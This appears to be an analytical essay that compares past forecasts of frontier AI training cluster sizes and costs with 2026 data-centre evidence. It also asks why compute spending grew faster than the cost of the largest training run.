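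### Aschenbrenner's table

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects the largest training cluster every two years:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4's cluster) | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Billions |
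| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion |

The table assumes that training compute grows tenfold every two years and that each H100-equivalent (computing capacity equal to one H100 chip) needs a kilowatt. Aschenbrenner assumed $25,000 per H100 and doubled it to cover everything else on the site. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the clusters of 2026, 2028 and 2030 would cost $50 billion, $500 billion and $5 trillion. He also expected computing power per dollar to improve by about 35 per cent a year. Applying that improvement from 2024 lowers the costs to $27 billion, $150 billion and $830 billion. On his own assumptions, the 2028 cluster would therefore be at the low end of "hundreds of billions".

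Aschenbrenner argued that quoting GPT-4's rental cost of $100 million was a mistake, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months and a developer also needs the chips for experiments and failed runs. Even so, the purchase price of a cluster is not the cost of one model. His first reason is also weaker now that SpaceX rents large parts of Colossus to Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

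### Two projects called Stargate

In March 2024 the press reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion computer called Stargate. *Situational Awareness* mentions the rumour and gives 2028 as the date. The reports implied no particular figure for 2026.

The Stargate programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025 was a $500 billion plan for many data centres. By September 2025 the partners planned 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). Spread evenly, that is about $133 billion a year, the closest figure to a forecast for 2026.

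Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all seven US sites in April 2026. Together the sites should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but the largest accounts for only 2.2 gigawatts. Even if the whole programme succeeds, the average site will cost about $70 billion.

Announcements can mislead readers about how much capacity is running. Constellation Research wrote in September 2025 that the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, could deliver 5.5 gigawatts, but that figure presumably belonged to the newly announced sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the one building then in operation had about 0.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, worth $3.9 billion including the building's share of the site. All eight buildings were probably running by November 2026, at a total cost of $31.2 billion. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene, and Microsoft took the neighbouring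 site.

### The compute figures in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecasts that a leading company will use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents across all its sites in 2026. Its tables give two different figures for compute spending that year, $30 billion and $40 billion. At the scenario's price of $20,000 per H100-equivalent, that hardware would be worth $80 billion. By the end of 2027, the company would have at least 15 million H100-equivalents and draw about 10 gigawatts.

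These forecasts have held up well so far. In the scenario, the leading company averaged 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million over that year, an average of about 900,000 if growth was steady. Another fourfold rise would give OpenAI an average of 3.7 million in 2026. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute that year, more than either of the scenario's figures. For 2027, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts.

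AI 2027 was much less accurate about single training runs. In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027 and uses 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The company devotes 36 per cent of its computing to the run, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for a year. The run would cost $14 billion to $19 billion at the scenario's yearly spending of $7,500 to $10,000 per H100-equivalent. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known model, used about a twentieth as many operations in training. Even Agent-1, which finishes training in February 2026 in the scenario, would have needed four times as many operations as Astra.

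### Converting gigawatts into dollars

Developers usually announce the size of a data centre in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts power into money with a fixed price:

capital cost = IT power × $38 billion per gigawatt

IT power is the power that the computing equipment can draw. Of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt of IT power, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. A site's total power also includes cooling and other overheads, so the cost per gigawatt of total power is lower, typically about $30 billion.

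Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is nearly the same when converted to IT power. Epoch AI assumes that IT power is 1.14 times the power of the AI servers alone, so the converted figure is $38.6 billion per gigawatt ($44 billion ÷ 1.14). A reader who doesn't check which kind of power "a gigawatt" refers to could be wrong about the cost by almost half.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic's borrowing arrangements suggest about $45 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity. Per gigawatt, that is at most $34.5 billion of debt for the equipment and $10.6 billion for the buildings. The buildings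 would cost more if the developers also put in their own money.

For Colossus 2, SpaceX's accounts leave little room for a price much above Epoch AI's. The site has 1.246 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI, so it would have cost

1.246 × $38 billion ≈ $47 billion

At $50 billion a gigawatt, the site would have cost $62 billion. SpaceX's AI segment reported about $58 billion of capital spending from the start of 2024 to September 2026, which also covered Colossus 1 and equipment that wasn't yet running. The higher price would be consistent with that spending only if SpaceX leased some of the chips or paid for much of the site after September.

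The power figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 2, that range corresponds to a cost of $34 billion to $66 billion, before allowing for errors in the price.

### The forecasts for 2026 and the sites that exist

| Forecast | What it measures | Value for 2026 | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
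| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest training cluster | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 gigawatt, tens of billions of dollars | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, 1.25 gigawatts, about $47 billion |
| Press reports, March 2024 | One computer for Microsoft and OpenAI | None; $100 billion in 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin: $86 billion expected in 2028 |
| Stargate, January 2025 | A programme of many sites | About $133 billion, if spread evenly | Abilene complete at $31 billion; work under way at six other US sites |
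| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, April 2025 | Hardware of the largest cluster | $21 billion, 0.9 gigawatts | Colossus 2: about $32 billion of hardware |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | All of one company's computing | 4 million H100-equivalents on average, $30 billion to $40 billion | OpenAI: 1.7 million at the end of 2025, $50 billion of planned spending |

The value from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is an interpolation. The paper starts from Colossus, which had $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, and extends past trends to a cluster in June 2030 with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a 9-gigawatt power supply. At that rate, the cost of the most expensive cluster would grow 1.9-fold a year, compared with about 2.4-fold a year from Colossus to Colossus 2.

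Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was right on all three counts, which is impressive given that the largest clusters had about 100,000 chips when he made it. However, he was forecasting the size of training clusters, and the match is with a whole site, Colossus 2, which three companies share.

Only one other site, the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, has passed a gigawatt of IT power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the campus had reached 1.04 gigawatts and had cost $39.3 billion by October 2026. It has 818,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Abilene, which cost $8 billion less. Amazon's chips perform less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest ones, so a site's cost is only a rough guide to the training it can support.

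### Whether a site will cost $100 billion by 2027

At $38 billion a gigawatt, $100 billion pays for 2.6 gigawatts of IT power. No site that Epoch AI tracks is due to reach that size by the end of 2027, or even by the end of 2029:

| Site | Latest estimate | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.25 gigawatts, $47 billion | 1.53 gigawatts, $58 billion in early 2027 |
| New Carlisle | 1.04 gigawatts, $39 billion | 1.93 gigawatts, $73 billion in 2028 |
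| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.37 gigawatts, $14 billion | 2.26 gigawatts, $86 billion in mid-2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Nothing running | 1.75 gigawatts, $67 billion in late 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Nothing running | 1.12 gigawatts, $42 billion at the end of 2028; 2.06 gigawatts, $78 billion a year later |

These sizes come mostly from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The costs of New Carlisle at full size and of Stargate New Mexico are based on the same $38 billion per gigawatt.

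In 2025, the forecast looked nearly right. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site would draw 3.3 gigawatts in total by late 2027, which implies a cost of $99 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt. Microsoft has since replaced part of the design, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects a slightly smaller site in May 2028. This site is the closest match to the $100 billion computer described in the 2024 reports. It involves the same two companies, since Microsoft owns the chips and OpenAI probably uses them, and it is due in the same year at a cost about 14 per cent lower.

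Epoch AI has lowered its projections for other large sites too. On 5 November 2026 its dashboard still showed Hyperion reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projected 2.8 million at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million at the end of 2029. The new dates follow the local utility's schedule for the gas power plants that will supply the campus. Aschenbrenner had expected power to be the scarcest input, and it does seem to determine how fast Hyperion grows. In October Epoch AI also cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

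The trend in the largest site's power capacity points to an earlier date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that this capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues from Colossus 2's 1.25 gigawatts, the largest site will reach 2.6 gigawatts around the end of October 2027. For a date this close, construction sites are better evidence than the trend. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so one opening by the end of 2027 should have been under construction since late 2025. Epoch AI's database covers only about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the sites it misses are mostly smaller, and a project this large would be hard to overlook.

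A $100 billion data centre is therefore unlikely to be operating by the end of 2027, and 2028 or 2029 is a better guess. A higher price per gigawatt would change this estimate only a little. At Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would cost about $77 billion at its planned size, and Fairwater would pass $100 billion in 2028.

Amodei's forecast was looser. He said companies would probably have the *ambition* to build such clusters by 2027, which they already do. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the size as 8 gigawatts. The two figures would agree if 10 gigawatts is the total power and 8 is the IT power, and both would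 then imply a cost of about $300 billion. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a much higher total, which matches Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt for 10 gigawatts.

Nvidia has agreed to back a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, which would cost $128 billion to $162 billion at Epoch AI's prices, depending on which kind of power the 4.25 gigawatts refers to. At the usual pace, a single gigawatt started in August 2026 would be finished in about September 2028, and 4.25 gigawatts would presumably take longer.

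Hyperion may also pass $100 billion eventually. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts the projected cost above $200 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's $78 billion. *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, from the state's development agency, Opportunity Louisiana, describes a campus with 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, which would cost $190 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. The $200 billion figure is therefore reasonable for the whole plan, while Epoch AI's covers the part it expects to be running by the end of 2029.

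### Why a commitment is not a cluster

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to about $800 billion, and they seem to differ because they include different commitments. Mowshowitz's figure, the highest, probably adds the SpaceX capacity and the directly leased data centres to Forlini's total. Two other totals, $518 billion and $637 billion, differ by $119 billion, so the larger may be the smaller plus the SpaceX contract, which is worth up to $120.5 billion.

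Even the smallest of these totals is more than ten times the cost of Colossus 2, but Anthropic isn't buying a machine ten times as large. Only about $70 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so this pays for roughly 5 to 7 gigawatts, spread over many sites and shared between customers and research.

The TPU deal that Epoch AI describes shows how the quantities differ for the same equipment. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It draws the money in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic deploys more TPUs, has promised to cover part of the investors' losses if Anthropic stops paying, which lowers the interest rate on most of the debt. The average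 rate is about 6 per cent. If Anthropic's payments cover the whole debt with interest in equal yearly amounts, they come to

$34.5 billion ÷ 4.21 ≈ $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion over five years

where 4.21 is the present value of $1 a year for five years at 6 per cent. A 90-day training run on every one of these racks would use up about $2 billion of the payments. So the same equipment has a price of $34.5 billion, creates a commitment of about $41 billion, and could carry out a run costing about $2 billion, plus the rent for the buildings and the electricity.

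Adding such figures together counts the same chips more than once. The investors report a loan, the equipment company a purchase and Anthropic a lease, and a newspaper may report all three as investment in AI. Stargate has the same problem, because Oracle buys the chips at Abilene and OpenAI pays to use them.

A large commitment can also be spread across several sites. Five project companies are financing buildings for Anthropic on five separate sites. The largest, Meridian Arc, has 430 megawatts of IT capacity and would cost about $16 billion with its hardware, a third of the price of Colossus 2. A commitment can also shrink. Anthropic and SpaceX each have the right to end their contract early, and if either does, Anthropic will never pay most of the total.

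### The share of a site that one run would use

A training run that used an entire $100 billion site for 90 days would cost about $6 billion. Computing hardware makes up $68 billion of the site's price and, by the formula of Cottier and colleagues, would lose about 8 per cent of its value, or $5.4 billion, in that time. Electricity would add about $0.6 billion, assuming 3.3 gigawatts of total power at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. A $10 billion run would occupy the whole site for five months.

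Developers don't normally use a site in this way. Aschenbrenner noted that in 2024 Meta had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters.

Performing GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ training operations in 90 days would require about 305,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, or about a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2. A $100 billion site would have the capacity of 3.1 million H100s if its chips were like those at Colossus 2, and 6.7 million if they were like those Epoch AI expects at Hyperion. A 90-day run of Astra's size would use 5 to 10 per cent of that capacity.

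By the end of 2027 the largest run will probably be bigger, but how much bigger depends on which trend continues:

| Growth in training compute after Astra | Chips for a 90-day run at the end of 2027 | Share of a $100 billion site | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times a year, the pace from Grok 4 to Astra | 600,000 H100-equivalents | 9 to 19 per cent | $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion |
| 5 times a year, the trend since 2020 | 2.3 million H100-equivalents | 34 to 74 per cent | $2 billion to $4.5 billion |

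The second row is close to Epoch AI's November 2025 projection that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The first row is based on only two models, but its slower pace is more recent. At that pace, at least four-fifths of a $100 billion site would be free for experiments, smaller models and customers.

A developer could also spread one training run over several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that companies may do this more often as it becomes harder to supply enough power to one site. If they do, the price of the largest site will no longer limit the cost of a run, and a $10 billion run could come before any $100 billion data centre is finished.

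## Why spending grew faster than the cost of a single run

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but there is no good evidence that any single training run has cost as much as $2 billion. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the cost of the largest known run rose about 2.2-fold a year. The rate is nearly the same for amortised cost, which rose from $40 million to roughly $580 million, and rental cost, which rose from $78 million to roughly $1.3 billion. OpenAI's total compute spending has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold. Over three and a half years, 2.2-fold annual growth multiplies a cost by 16, threefold growth by 47 and fourfold growth by 128.

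At rental prices, GPT-4.5 accounted for about 6 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and Astra accounted for about 2.6 per cent of the 2026 budget. The largest run's share therefore fell by a factor of about 2.2 in two years.

### The newest models

OpenAI called Astra its largest training run and said it used more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Each chip, an Nvidia Grace Blackwell, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about 110 days to perform the 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates the run required. If the hardware cost as much per unit of computing as it did at Colossus 2, the run would have used up about $520 million of chip value and $60 million of electricity. The total matches the $580 million obtained by scaling from Grok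 4, but both calculations rely on the same estimate of operations.

OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, and outsiders can't easily work out when it started. In March 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects such remarks, takes this to mean GPT-6, but the date fits GPT-5.5 at least as well, because that model came out six weeks later.

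A model described as "trained on 100,000 chips" also may not have used them all for the whole run. OpenAI and Nvidia both said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of that size, but SemiAnalysis's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) says that only the reinforcement learning took place there, and that it never reached that scale. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*), which supports SemiAnalysis's account. If only one stage of Astra's training used the whole cluster, its run may have cost less than the estimates above.

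Anthropic has not given a cost for Claude Mythos Preview, which it introduced in April 2026. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guessed that Mythos and GPT-5.5 each took about 10²⁷ operations to train. The commenter started from what a developer could compute with 200,000 H100s in three months, using 8-bit arithmetic. Renting those chips for three months would cost about $860 million at $2 an hour per chip, or $1.2 billion at October 2026 prices. The guess is probably too high for GPT-5.5, because Epoch AI's figure for Astra, OpenAI's largest run, is slightly lower.

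Anthropic's accounts are consistent with a Mythos run of this size but not with a much larger one. Anthropic spent between $5.4 billion and $6.8 billion on computing in the two quarters before April 2026. The guessed cost of the run is 13 to 22 per cent of that. Even if half of that spending had gone into Mythos, the run would have cost about $3 billion.

No credible cost figure has come out for Google's Gemini 4 or for Anthropic's later Mythos and Fable models. The highest recent figure for frontier models in general comes from Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, who said training one costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. Cisco sells network equipment to data centres, and the article gives no method for the estimate. The figure is more believable as a development cost than as the cost of a single run. If final runs take 10 to 23 per cent of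 research compute, a model with a final run like Astra's would account for $2.6 billion to $13.5 billion of research compute.

### Spending that never reaches a frontier model

Much of the reported spending buys computing for purposes other than training frontier models. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but part of that pays for future capacity, such as data centre leases and power contracts, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest ran, among other things, image generators, smaller companies' language models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks.

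Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at that time. The cluster that trained Astra would have been about 1.6 per cent of them. A rise in the industry's total spending is therefore very weak evidence of what happened to the cost of the largest run. But the cluster's small share of the world's chips can't explain why the run's share of OpenAI's own budget also fell.

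### Cheaper gains from reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's central estimates of the inputs to GPT-4.5's training imply about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent utilisation. GPT-5, which OpenAI released six months later, very likely used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reinforcement learning temporarily offering unusually large gains for the compute it used.

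Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to teach models to reason at length before answering, which made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, tripling pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling post-training would add $4 million. Epoch AI estimates from limited data that a developer could instead use the new methods to cut pre-training to $20 million with no loss of performance, though the saving depends on the benchmark.

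OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts, which takes longer and costs more with a larger model. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more good training tasks than it had, and it was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (autumn 2025) reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

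GPT-4.5 did about as well as its pre-training compute would predict, or better, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, although many people concluded from the model that larger pre-training runs had stopped working. The prediction is for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. It extends the relationship between pre-training compute and test scores in eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of one another. This assumes that OpenAI's models improve with scale in the same way as Meta's. If they do, the larger run worked as expected but was poor value compared with reinforcement learning.

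Reinforcement learning could not stay cheap for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling it up tenfold every four months, which would take it from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. xAI reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Once the two stages cost the same, tripling the reinforcement learning doubles the cost of the whole run.

Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Astra took about 3.6 times as much as GPT-4.5. The trend since 2020, fivefold growth a year, would have produced an 11-fold increase over the same 18 months. Training runs have started growing again but are still below the trend.

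### Experiments, data and automated researchers

Experiments have probably taken a growing share of OpenAI's research compute. GPT-4.5 took about 8 per cent of it in 2024, while Astra took 4 to 5 per cent of the 2026 budget if research gets between $25 billion and $36 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion. (Part of that budget pays for computing after Astra was finished, so the comparison exaggerates the fall somewhat.)

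Developers test ideas in smaller runs because a mistake in a large one is expensive. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said developers want to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before they commit to the big run, according to *Transformer*. As final runs get more expensive, it makes sense to spend more on checking the methods first. Developers also have far more room for mid-sized runs than they used to. Lee calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025).

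If exploration accounts for the high spending, companies that follow the leaders should need less of it. Denain and Wu tested this using the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of copying Claude's behaviour on a large scale, put more than twice as large a share of its research compute into final runs as OpenAI did. Z.ai also trails the leaders, but its share was close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies is too little to establish whether followers need less exploration.

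Some research spending has little to do with training runs of any size. According to Kan and colleagues, Google budgeted at least $100 million in 2025 to buy difficult science questions for training its models, more than GPT-4's final training run cost. Researchers also now use AI models to write and run their code. At OpenAI, this use, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing it requires is a research cost, even though the chips are running finished models.

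### Serving customers

Serving customers uses many of the same chips as training, and demand has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on running its models from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model. That is about ten times the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run.

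Serving took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 essay, puts the current share at close to half or more. If serving's share rose from a quarter to half, research's share fell from about 74 per cent to 50, a factor of 1.5. Astra's share of the budget was lower than GPT-4.5's by a factor of 2.2, so the growth in serving would explain roughly half of the decline and changes within research the rest. Serving explains much less if Sacra's projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026 is right, because that is 28 per cent of $50 billion.

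Developers don't want serving customers to crowd out training. The essay repeats a joke that the point of revenue is to convince investors to pay for bigger models. In April 2026 Altman said OpenAI was pulling back from Sora, its video generator, because it needed to concentrate compute on the next generation of models, according to *GPT 6*. This in effect freed chips for other work, including training. Better chips and software also help. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, so the same computing capacity can now serve more customers.

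The cost of serving also affects how large a model a developer wants to train in the first place, since every additional active parameter adds to the cost of every answer. A rule of thumb from the same forum thread as the Mythos guess shows how much this could matter. If the best use of compute is to train on about 120 tokens for each active parameter, a run of 10²⁷ operations calls for a model of this size:

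6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 10²⁷

active parameters ≈ 1.2 trillion

Such a model might have 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, including the inactive ones. A standard server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes of memory, far too little to hold it, and splitting the model across many servers makes it slow and expensive to run. Nvidia's newer racks have 14 to 20 terabytes. On this argument, even developers that could afford a 10²⁷-operation run had little use for one until those racks became common, starting in late 2025. Other commenters dispute the estimated model sizes, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the model's design.

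### Better chips and the length of a run

Improved chips reduce the cost of experiments and serving as well as training runs, so they can't explain why total spending grew faster than the cost of the largest run. They do explain why dollar costs grew more slowly than training compute.

Runs also have a practical maximum length, because chips and methods improve while a developer waits. Suppose a company wants the best possible model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, while starting later gives it better chips and algorithms. If the run lasts *L* years and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the useful computation is proportional to

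L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so

g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.40

L = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. With Dario Amodei's fourfold rate for algorithms and Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 1.49, the limit would be 6.7 months.

The largest runs haven't reached this limit. GPT-4.5 probably trained for three to five and a half months, and Astra for perhaps four. The typical length of a run has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Competition probably keeps runs short for now, because a company's rivals release several models during an eight-month run.

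The 8.6-month limit on training time will matter more for a $10 billion run. At $2 an hour, $10 billion buys 5 billion H100-hours, enough to run about 800,000 H100s for the full 8.6 months or 2.3 million for 90 days. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs can't get any longer, developers can keep up that pace only by adding chips faster.

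### Waiting for sites

In early 2025 no developer could comfortably have done a training run of 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, and Josh You told Transformer that the run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He said that using about half of the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". The chips were also spread across different sites. Colossus was thought to be the only site large enough for the run, so other companies would have had to connect several data centres and accept lower efficiency.

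Earlier GPT models each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. To repeat that increase every two years, a company would have to expand its computing capacity tenfold a year, which was unrealistic in You's view. Repeating it every three years would still require almost fivefold annual growth. OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year.

A large data centre takes about two years to build, so companies pay for much of it long before any model trains there. If construction spending triples every year and chips start training a year after companies pay for them, this year's spending will be three times the amount spent on the chips now in use. The delay affects capital spending most, because a company that rents capacity usually starts paying when it becomes available.

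Site capacity is a weaker explanation for late 2026. Astra needed about a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2, so developers could now fit a run several times larger than Astra if they were willing to take chips from other uses.

### Renting and owning

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so a large training run takes up contracted capacity that could otherwise serve paying customers. The companies can rent more at short notice, but only at high prices. Prices per chip-hour rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

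Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of their chips and can move them to a training run without signing a new contract. But they give up the rent they could charge for those chips, and SpaceX has leased out much of Colossus. About half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, shares the other half with products such as search and advertising. At Meta, training similarly competes for chips with the systems that rank posts and advertisements.

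Meta's experience with Llama 4 Behemoth may also have discouraged others. The model was one of the few to use more than three times GPT-4's training compute by September 2025, but Epoch AI noted that it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. Most leading models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than that.

### Delayed or undisclosed runs

The explanations so far suggest that developers found better uses for their money than a multi-billion-dollar run. But they may only have postponed such runs, or carried them out without announcing them.

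The evidence for a delay in larger training runs is fairly good. According to Willison (2025), when Anthropic confirmed the modest cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it added that future models would be much bigger. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first increase in pre-training scale since GPT-4.5. OpenAI credits the later Astra model to large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. You (2025) did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027. Astra's total of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which includes reinforcement learning, is consistent with that forecast.

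The case for hidden runs rests mostly on missing information. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's abilities, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier above Opus, and Mythos costs five times as much per token. This suggests a larger model, although prices also include profit. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large increase in its capabilities. This shows that a developer will keep a leading model from the public, but Anthropic did announce the model and publish a long safety report.

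Some companies could hide an expensive training run more easily than others. Anthropic's accounts nearly rule out a $10 billion run before October 2026, while OpenAI's spending is large enough to include one. Google could hide a run most easily, because it owns its chips and doesn't report DeepMind's computing separately. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, half of that for 90 days would be worth $2.2 billion to $5.4 billion. Nothing published suggests that Google did such a run, but outsiders would have no obvious way to notice it.

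OpenAI's next large run should help show whether the fall in the largest run's share of spending reflects a delay or a lasting change. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. If one run used all of them for 110 days, it would cost about $2.3 billion on the amortised measure and $5.3 billion at rental prices. If OpenAI instead divides them among experiments, several models and customers, the largest run's share of spending will probably keep falling.

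If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4.5, it would reach about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations in September 2027. At the slower pace between Grok 4 and Astra, it would reach only about 1.6 × 10²⁷. A result near the higher number would mean that developers had postponed their large runs and were catching up.

Hidden training runs would be harder to detect. An unusually good new model wouldn't prove that one took place, since better methods could also produce such a model. The best evidence would be a breakdown of research compute between final runs and experiments, including the runs behind unreleased models. MiniMax and Z.ai published enough about their spending and models for outsiders to estimate this split for released models. A prospectus from OpenAI could allow a similar estimate if it separated research compute from other costs, but outsiders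 would still need each model's training compute, which OpenAI no longer publishes.
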